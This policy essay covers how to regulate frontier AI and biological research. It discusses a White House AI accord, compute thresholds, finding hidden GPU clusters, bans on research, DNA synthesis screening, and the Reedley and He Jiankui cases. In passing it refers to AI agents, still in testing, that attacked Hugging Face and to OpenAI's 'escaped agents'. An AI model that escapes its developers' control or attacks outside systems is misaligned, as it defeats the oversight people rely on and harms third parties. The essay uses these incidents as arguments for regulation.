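The accord is broader than the AI Act in one respect, because its controls clearly cover models that a company has not released. They apply "during training and deployment", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The companies could also start applying the controls immediately, whereas the FRONTIER Act may never pass.

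The accord is weak because nobody can enforce it. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, it does not name an auditor or a common testing method. It leaves the companies to develop standards together. The auditor reports to the company's board. If the board ignores a warning, the accord does not require anyone to tell the government, and it sets no penalty.

The administration added deadlines in December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). These deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments, but a company could meet all of them by hiring a friendly auditor and adopting weak standards.

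Signing might still have legal consequences. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, a state could sue it for deception, much as California has sued OpenAI. The accord also says that it "may make sense" to put its steps into law as the technology develops. A law would mainly add what the accord lacks, such as a regulator that receives the auditor's findings and can act on them.

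### Company arguments and regulatory capture

Not all large AI companies oppose binding rules. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in its final stages. OpenAI and Meta also responded favourably, and OpenAI welcomed the possibility that the law would fit with federal rules (Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). A company that already pays for careful testing benefits when its rivals have to do the same. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, though their employers did not necessarily agree.

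One argument against mandatory rules is that regulators might require a test just before researchers find a better one, and companies would have to keep spending money on the old test. OpenAI has also argued for releasing AI broadly so that society can adapt to it. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare this to making driving safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But governments also impose safety standards on car manufacturers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so rules for the public's use of AI would not have stopped them.

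Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, warned that SB 53 could strengthen the largest companies. This is one form of *regulatory capture*, in which regulated companies shape their regulator's rules or decisions for their own benefit. An established developer might welcome a costly audit if it kept new competitors out. SB 53 is a weak example, because it exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The concern would be more serious for a licence that every developer needed before training a model, especially if existing companies helped write its conditions.

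Companies can also capture governments through money and expertise. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. About half was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A government in that position has a reason to be lenient. A regulator that hires most of its experts from the companies, and expects them to return there, may be lenient without deliberately choosing to be.

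To make capture harder, a regulator could assign auditors to companies and pay them from a levy on the industry. It could also publish audit findings, with trade secrets removed, so that outside researchers could challenge them. Overlapping authorities also help. California sued OpenAI within two months of the White House endorsing self-policing, despite the state's financial interest in the company. If federal law displaced state rules on audits and incident reports, oversight would depend more on a single federal regulator resisting the industry's influence.

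## Covering small AI developers and research groups

Most of the duties that apply to OpenAI or Google do not apply to a start-up, a university group or someone who downloads a model and modifies it at home. Lawmakers left these developers out because training a leading model cost more than such developers could afford. The exemption becomes riskier as a given capability becomes cheaper to reproduce.

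### Why laws exempt small developers

The most common reason for exempting small developers is cost. Much of the work in an outside audit is the same whether the developer has ten employees or ten thousand. If an audit costs $1 million, a company that earns $500 million spends 0.2 percent of its revenue on it, while one that earns $5 million spends 20 percent. Some small developers would give up, which would leave the largest companies with fewer competitors. Representative Jay Obernolte says his FRONTIER Act focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models" so that it does not undermine American innovation, according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

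Universities also appeal to academic freedom, because a researcher who needs a permit before each experiment can study only what officials allow. Academic computer scientists also often publish their methods and code, so outsiders can already see much of what they do.

But a developer's size is a poor guide to how much harm its model could cause. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's summary of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill's spending test covers some developers with little revenue. According to PolicyRisk, the bill also counts affiliates, so a large company could not avoid the duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. However, neither rule would cover a group that obtains a capable model for free.

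### Where duties begin

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in four proposals for international agreements. The table lists these thresholds alongside those in the main laws and bills, and converts limits on computing speed into the equivalent number of H100 chips running at peak speed.

| Rule or proposal | Where duties begin | Where a ban begins |
|---|---|---|
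| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic-risk duties | No ban based on compute |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | No ban based on compute |
| June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act | $500 million in revenue, for developers of the most powerful models | No ban based on compute |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending | No ban based on compute |
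| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1,000 H100s | 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 100,000 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 100 H100s | 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 10,000 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No separate lower threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP |

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the revenue test in the June draft. The draft's sponsors cut the revenue threshold to a tenth when they wrote the FRONTIER Act a month later, but added the spending test. The treaty proposals differ from each other even more. A training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need no permission under Aguirre's plan but would be illegal under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

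A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, whether it is meant to cover only the leading developers or every dangerous model. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a threshold for the leading developers has to rise. A threshold for every dangerous model has to fall, because better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If that amount drops to a third each year and the largest runs keep growing at the same rate, then in two years the largest run will use 25 times as much computation as today's, and matching today's best model will take a ninth of the computation it takes now.

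The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold, but the Act gives no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP. The higher threshold would exclude more small developers, including some whose models are as capable as those that worried legislators when they wrote the Act.

### The AI Act's research exemption

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. The first covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It has no compute limit, so a university could train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, use it only for research and have none of the systemic-risk duties. The second covers work on any model before it reaches the market, and is at issue in the dispute over OpenAI's escaped agents.

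Suppose a laboratory in Lyon trains a large language model to study how such models learn biology. The Act does not apply while the laboratory keeps the model for research, but it does if the laboratory licenses the model to a drug company. A free public release is harder to classify. Under the Act, supplying a model free of charge can count as putting it on the market, but only in the course of a commercial activity, and lawyers could disagree about whether posting a model on a university's website is a commercial activity.

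A model's purpose is a poor test for whether security duties should apply, because a thief who copies the Lyon model gets the same capabilities whatever the laboratory's reasons for training it. Purpose is a reasonable test for duties such as writing a copyright policy, which matter mainly once a model has customers. Legislators could exempt research models from most paperwork but still require developers of those trained above some compute threshold to protect the weights and report serious incidents.

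### What a small group needs

Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used two generations of Meta's Llama models as yardsticks and estimated a four- to eightfold improvement. One of its 95 percent ranges ran from no improvement to tenfold. Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

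These differences matter a great deal for regulation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the number of years until it falls to a hundredth is

log 100 / log *g*.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in 6.6 years if *g* is 2, in 4.2 years if *g* is 3, in 2.6 years if *g* is 6, and in a little over a year if *g* is 60. A legislature might manage to revise a law within six years but would struggle to do so within one.

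Small groups may gain less from this progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the benefit of better methods depends heavily on the size of the training run. Most of the gain it measured at 2023 scale came from one change, replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An earlier estimate put ten years of progress at 22,000-fold, but for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP it could have been only 20-fold. The finding is a good reason to distrust smooth forecasts. But a single H100 performs 10¹⁶ operations in less than a minute, so the finding offers little reassurance about a group that can run 16 chips for several months.

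A small group can also build on models that others have trained. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can make the small model more capable than its own training computation would suggest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its estimates to isolate the effect of the final training run, so its figures do not include gains from distillation.

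Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, takes even less computing power. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train by mid-2025, the level at which their draft would ban new training. They accept that nobody can stop people from using those with published weights. A group with 16 H100s would take about six months to reach the draft's limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP.

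Running a published model takes the least equipment. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a few can then run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the draft could hold one of these models. Scher and colleagues accept this because they do not consider today's models catastrophically dangerous. If a developer published a catastrophically dangerous model, their 16-chip limit would be too high.

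### Misuse on ordinary computers

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) tested whether limits on computation could stop people from misusing small models. Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, conducted the study in three parts.

The first part measured how quickly the model size needed to reach a given average test score is shrinking. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard. The size needed to score 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to do well on these tests. The highest score on the leaderboard was only 52 percent, so the trend may not hold for the most capable models.

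The second part estimated the computation needed for harmful campaigns, including disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri based the size of the campaigns on real cases, such as one of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit vote. Puri then broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, measured the computation needed to generate each piece on an older Nvidia chip, the V100, and varied the assumptions to get a range. One V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip could handle most of the estimated workloads. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provide more computation than even the upper estimates required.

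In the third part, Puri made the same measurements for ordinary work: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting the structure of proteins, transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and training recommendation systems. Each took more computation than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also have blocked all five legitimate uses. The computation used for one biomedical experiment could have produced hundreds of millions of fake images or pieces of text.

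The study assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, are good enough for these campaigns. Puri says nobody has fully proved this, although one experiment found models with only 7 billion parameters more politically persuasive than a human control group. Even if the assumption holds, the result applies only to running small models for fraud and propaganda. Compute limits might still help prevent the training of a much more dangerous model, which takes far more chips.

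### Finding small clusters

Limits on large training runs work only if inspectors can find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under inspectors' control. They divide the task into three sub-problems:

1. *Preventing escape from the control regime.* No monitored data centre uses its chips for a banned purpose.
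2. *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.* Every new chip goes to a monitored data centre.
3. *Detecting hidden capacity.* Inspectors find the chips that people already own but have not declared.

They then ask how each becomes harder as smaller clusters become dangerous. Preventing escape becomes more expensive because there are more sites to watch, but it remains feasible. Inspectors can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work. If they still have doubts, they can cut the power.

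Preventing uncontrolled acquisition of advanced chips is also feasible for now, because few companies make them or the machines and memory they require. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Secret factories might become possible if much simpler chips were enough to break the agreement, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to be the harder problem well before then.

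As sites get smaller, detection of hidden computing capacity fails first. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Electricity records also become less useful, because millions of commercial customers use as much power as a 100-chip site.

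Sales records can help trace AI chips, but they leave large gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If just 1% of those were at a single hidden site, that site would have about 10,000 chips.

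How much a hidden site could do depends on its size. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100, 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. With 1,000 chips, it takes 2.5 million seconds, or about a month.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Cooling equipment visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
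| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | Nothing distinctive |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 80 years | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | Chillers like those on a hospital |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | Cooling towers or large chillers |

Scher and colleagues' estimate of two years for 16 chips assumes a less precise number format, which lets an H100 work more than twice as fast. Someone trying to evade a limit would choose the faster format, so regulators should plan for two years rather than five.

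The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore roughly matches what satellites can find today. A group with 1,000 chips would need eight years to reach it, and a group with 10,000 would probably be visible to satellites. But a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP depends on finding 1,000-chip sites, whose owners could break it within a month. Developers could weaken any of these limits by spreading training over many sites, because no single site would need to be large.

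Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single study, whose image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

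They also leave out consumer graphics chips, legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what governments should do after finding a violation. They reviewed eight proposals and found that most attention has gone to preventing escape from monitored data centres, and less to finding undeclared ones.

### Duties on cloud and chip suppliers

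If regulators cannot find every small group, they can turn to the companies that supply these groups. They could require cloud providers to verify who their large customers are, who owns them and what they want the chips for, much as banks check their own customers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American providers to check the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

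Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A warning at one-tenth of that would come after a customer had used 1,000 chips for a month. Very few university groups would trigger it, and those that did could explain their work in a short form. But a customer could stay below the warning level by dividing the work among ten providers, unless the providers shared their totals.

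Cloud records also don't cover chips that people buy. Barnett suggests limits on selling chips directly to small buyers, who would be encouraged to rent instead. This would keep most chips in large data centres that inspectors can find, but it would make small developers depend on a few cloud companies, some of which compete with them. A hospital might also be unwilling or unable to send patient data to an outside provider.

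Suppliers can also overlook a problem customer. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 members of Congress pushed for tighter export controls in the annual defence bill. Such controls mainly target foreign buyers, so they would do little about a small group inside the United States.

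### Capability tests and light registration

Another option is to impose duties on any model that shows a dangerous ability in testing, regardless of the developer's size or the amount of computation used. This *capability trigger* would cover a distilled model that a university made cheaply, but not a large model that only forecasts the weather.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate by capability, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. A test after training is too late to prevent that training, and it may miss some capabilities because, as Puri warns, developers acting in bad faith can train a model to do badly on the regulator's tests. The best time for a test is just before a developer publishes a model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. A government could pay for the test so that small groups had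 no financial reason to avoid it.

The regulator would still need to know that the model exists. *Light registration* would help by requiring anyone with more than a certain number of chips to give a name, an address, the number of chips and a contact for incidents. The duty could begin at 100 H100s, the threshold at which Miotti and colleagues would start to require a licence. That many chips would have cost about $3 million at 2025 prices, so their owner could afford the cost of registering. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide use at least as much power as 100 H100s, and a register of that length is manageable.

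A dishonest owner would not register, but the duty to do so would make concealment itself an offence, so an inspector who found an undeclared cluster would not have to prove what its owner had trained on it. Knowing the declared sites would also narrow the search for hidden ones. Researchers might fear that officials would later use the register to control their work, which is a good reason to leave research plans out of it. Registration at this level would not cover the fraud and disinformation in Puri's study, which require far less equipment than 100 H100s. Ordinary criminal law and better defences, such as software that detects cloned voices, are more promising against those harms.

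### Restricting research itself

None of these measures stops the steady fall in the computation that a dangerous model needs, so the draft by Scher and colleagues would also ban some research. They call this "normally a bad idea" but think the alternative is worse, because if training methods kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Governments might be unable to monitor these computers, and the authors think it would be wrong to try.

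One of them examined how governments could check such a ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips to come up with about half of those methods. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers usually need more chips to confirm a result, and inspectors would have a better chance of noticing these larger experiments.

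Scher lists 28 measures that could help. They include:

- rewards and asylum for whistleblowers;
- interviews with researchers, and international search warrants;
- AI systems that read an organisation's code and report only suspected violations;
- review of research plans before work starts, and of papers before publication;
- checks that large training runs do not use any new method.

Rewards for whistleblowers are easy to set up and have a good precedent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards should work better against a secret state laboratory with hundreds of staff than against three people with a rented server, because so small a group has few members who could report it. Checks on large training runs could help with small groups, because one that secretly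 discovered a better method could not use it on a monitored cluster without revealing it.

The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher thinks that perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, and informally estimates that a criminal ban would cut total research effort to 1–10 percent of its earlier level. Both figures assume that people do most of the research. If AI systems could do it themselves, a hidden computing cluster would be enough to continue it, and there would be no researchers to interview. Scher is uncertain whether countries could verify a ban.

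One objection, based on free inquiry, is that officials would decide which questions scientists may ask. Scher accepts that governments could use these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Nuclear physics offers a precedent, since American law treats weapon designs as secret from the moment someone creates them. But a weapon design has few other uses, whereas a method that lets a model learn from less data could help a hospital with only a few hundred scans as well as a company building a frontier model. A reviewer would have to guess which use would matter more, and Scher concedes that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

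Small groups would bear much of the burden of a ban. A large company could still earn money by running its existing models, but a university department that studies training methods could no longer do that research. A government that is undecided about a ban could require registration and supplier records without forbidding any experiment, and it would then know where the chips are if it later decided to go further.

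## Covering small biology laboratories

Dangerous biological work needs far less equipment than frontier AI, so a rule that exempts small laboratories would exempt many of the places where such work could be done. Governments have instead tied rules to a laboratory's funding, its location and the materials it buys.

### Funding rules and a city ordinance in the 1970s

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA but had no power to impose them. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, published guidelines based on their work. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, specified which experiments required each level, and prohibited a few experiments. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding, but a company that paid for its own research did not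 have to follow them.

The NIH could act quickly because an agency can attach conditions to its grants without a new law. In 1977 and 1978, Congress debated several bills that would have covered private laboratories too, but passed none.

Losing a grant can be an effective punishment. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. The NIH concluded that he had broken its rules, and he lost federal grants. The case shows that funding conditions can apply to research done abroad, where American regulators have little authority. But the NIH could act only afterwards, and only because Cline depended on its money.

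Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated recombinant DNA research by location. When Harvard planned a laboratory for the second-highest containment level in 1976, the city council called a temporary halt to such work and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom did this kind of research, to study it. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that required everyone working with recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Harvard and private companies alike, to follow the NIH guidelines and some additional rules.

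The ordinance did not drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened a laboratory in Cambridge a few years later, and the city now has one of the densest biotechnology clusters in the world. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology probably attracted companies more than the ordinance did, but clear local rules were evidently not a serious obstacle. The ordinance's weakness was that it applied only within the city limits.

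### How the November 2026 policy works

Regulation of laboratories through their DNA suppliers came later, and Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made a virus from chemicals. Private companies then developed software to check DNA orders, and the US government issued its first guidance in 2010 as voluntary best practice.

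Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* defended the voluntary approach by arguing that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when technology moves. But according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the voluntary guidance had also gone twelve years without changing, although the industry had grown considerably.

In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal life-science funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement, due within 90 days. The replacement was published 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, and suppliers spent much of that time unsure what to prepare for. Ram (2026) noted in October that a stricter standard was due to start on the 13th, but that the guidance that companies needed to apply it had still not appeared.

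The new policy works as follows:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern and tests the software that looks for them.
2. A supplier that wants certification must use software that NIST has verified. It must also check who its customers are.
3. A researcher with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers.
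4. The supplier runs every order of 50 or more nucleotides through the software. The 2024 framework started at 200.
5. If the software flags an order, its operator reports this directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier looks into the order and reports any concern it cannot resolve.
6. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

A laboratory with a benchtop machine no longer sends its orders to a supplier, so the policy moves the check into the machine. The duties phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

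Most of the penalties fall on the customer. Besides the loss of funding, the Nuclear Threat Initiative points to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. A laboratory that collects grant money while breaking the grant's conditions could be liable. The Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, so a technician who sees a colleague buy from an uncertified supplier has a financial reason to report it. Because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, university purchasing departments will probably block uncertified suppliers.

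Testing by NIST may be the most important change, because suppliers that promise to screen do not always do it well. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of a dangerous virus's genome. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening. Most of these companies would have complied with a rule that only required them to have a screening procedure.

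NIST may not have the staff for this. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but warns that the agency has a lot to do in a short time, without certain funding (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that a customer could still divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in laboratories.

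### Laboratories without federal money

Like the 1976 guidelines, the policy leaves out privately funded laboratories and individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

Some of these laboratories will have their orders screened anyway, because a supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to check everyone. But a supplier that sells only to private customers gains little from certification, and skipping the checks lets it offer lower prices and faster delivery. Customers who want to avoid attention would also have a reason to choose such a supplier.

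A law could close much of this gap by placing the duty on the supplier, whoever the customer is. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a programme at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of gaps in existing federal powers.

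H.R. 10197 is a bipartisan bill on the same subject in the House. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks each bill has strengths and wants the sponsors to merge them. The combined law it proposes would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, including their sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have one year to issue binding rules and would then review them every two years. Both bills will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027.

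Political conditions are unusually good because major suppliers want mandatory rules. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed in June by life scientists, technologists and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. A statute would also last longer than the November policy, which a later president could withdraw as easily as Trump withdrew his predecessor's order.

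Industry support is also a reason for some caution. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn of regulatory capture by large suppliers. They suggest expanding the market for independent screening services, so that a small supplier could buy screening instead of building its own system.

### Suppliers in other countries

Several other governments have proposed or published screening rules, but few have made them binding. The table combines Mehta and Hopkins' October 2026 comparison with the two American measures adopted that autumn.

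| Jurisdiction | Whose orders suppliers must screen | Main penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal policy | Customers with federal life-science funding | Loss of the customer's funding | Phasing in until October 2027 |
| California, AB 1864 | All customers | Up to $5,000 a day for the supplier | Signed in September 2026 |
| EU, proposed Biotech Act | All customers | Up to 5 percent of the supplier's annual worldwide revenue | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
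| New Zealand, Gene Technology Bill | All customers, with details left to regulators | Offences for non-compliance | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
| United Kingdom, screening guidance | Nobody's, since the guidance is voluntary | None | Published in October 2024 |

The EU proposal would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. Suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. Member states would audit suppliers, focusing on the riskiest. Relying on national authorities could repeat a problem with the GDPR, in which one slow authority delays enforcement for everyone, although DNA suppliers are less concentrated in one country than technology companies are in Ireland.

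A fine set as a percentage of revenue rises with a company's size, so small companies face light fines. A supplier with annual revenue of $10 million would risk at most $500,000 in the EU, compared with $1.825 million for a full year of violations in California. The EU maximum exceeds California's only for suppliers with annual revenue above $36.5 million. The suppliers least likely to screen are often small, so a fixed minimum fine would make the EU's rule more effective.

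Estimates of how much of the industry already screens seem to conflict. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's capacity to make DNA. But Zakaria and colleagues cite a survey in which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers had screening that outsiders could identify. Both can be true if a few large companies make most of the DNA, and some small suppliers may screen without advertising it. According to EBRC, nobody knows what share of commercially made DNA has been screened by suppliers.

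An attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, so the number of such suppliers matters more for preventing misuse than their share of capacity. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. Out of 700 suppliers, that would be at least 560, or roughly 490 more than the survey could identify.

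They also want to keep bad actors from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. Certification makes this difficult, because honest customers need to know which suppliers are certified, and a public list also makes it easier to work out which ones are not.

American rules have some influence abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and that the benefits of US regulation could extend to roughly half of global orders because foreign suppliers want to keep those customers. This assumes that foreign suppliers screen all their customers, not just the American ones. A supplier with no American customers has no such incentive. Researchers in 15 African countries told interviewers that the suppliers they used did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules.

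Chinese suppliers matter most because there are so many of them and China has no mandatory screening, although the largest, BGI, GenScript and Tsingke, all belong to the consortium. ChinaTalk argues that screening suits cooperation between the United States and China because neither needs to wait for the other. Screening its own DNA orders makes a country safer whatever its rival does, whereas limiting its own missiles may leave it weaker if the rival cheats. Sharing the names of suspicious customers would be harder because it requires trust, but without such sharing, a buyer whom an American company has refused could try a Chinese one.

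Strict international standards could leave the weakest suppliers further behind. Zakaria and colleagues fear that companies in poorer countries will give up on screening if governments expect advanced methods from the start. They propose starting with basic checks of sequences and customers, using free or subsidised software, and adding more demanding steps later. Basic checks would still miss some sequences that an expert had disguised, but they would stop the simplest dangerous orders at suppliers that now check nothing.

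### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California's Central Valley, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found a working laboratory. Its operator, Prestige Biotech, sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. Officials later found nearly 1,000 mice and thousands of biological samples, some labeled with the names of infectious agents.

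A November 2023 House committee report on the case describes how little authority the federal government had. The select agent rules apply only to listed pathogens and toxins. Inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention saw no listed agent on the labels, and the committee criticised the agency for not testing the samples. The United States has no general licence for private laboratories that work with unlisted infectious agents. The company had no federal research grant, so funding conditions did not apply either. Screening DNA orders would probably have revealed nothing, since a laboratory can obtain infectious agents without synthesising them.

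Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* notes that the facility lacked required licences and biosafety oversight. City and county officials therefore had grounds to act under building and public health rules, but they needed a warrant to inspect the site in March 2023 and spent months clearing it. That October, federal prosecutors charged the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, over mislabelled test kits and false statements to the Food and Drug Administration, but not for keeping infectious agents in an unregistered laboratory.

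The case led to less change than its publicity suggested. California members of Congress introduced a bill against illegal laboratories in 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it. Trump's May 2025 order called for a strategy, including comprehensive DNA screening, to cover research without federal funding, but the November 2026 policy still leaves that research out. Mehta and Hopkins mention another illegal laboratory, which federal agents found near Las Vegas. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, such laboratories have operated until someone "uncovered" them "by accident".

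### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese health ministry standards from 2003 already prohibited fertility clinics from manipulating the genes of human embryos for reproduction, but no criminal law dealt specifically with the practice.

The journalist Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* was the first to expose the project publicly. He found an entry in a Chinese registry of clinical trials and published his story shortly before He Jiankui's own announcement. Several foreign scientists had known about the plans and had not made them public. Investigators in Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, deliberately avoided supervision and used a forged ethics approval.

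In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. As in Reedley, prosecutors had to rely on an offence written for a different problem.

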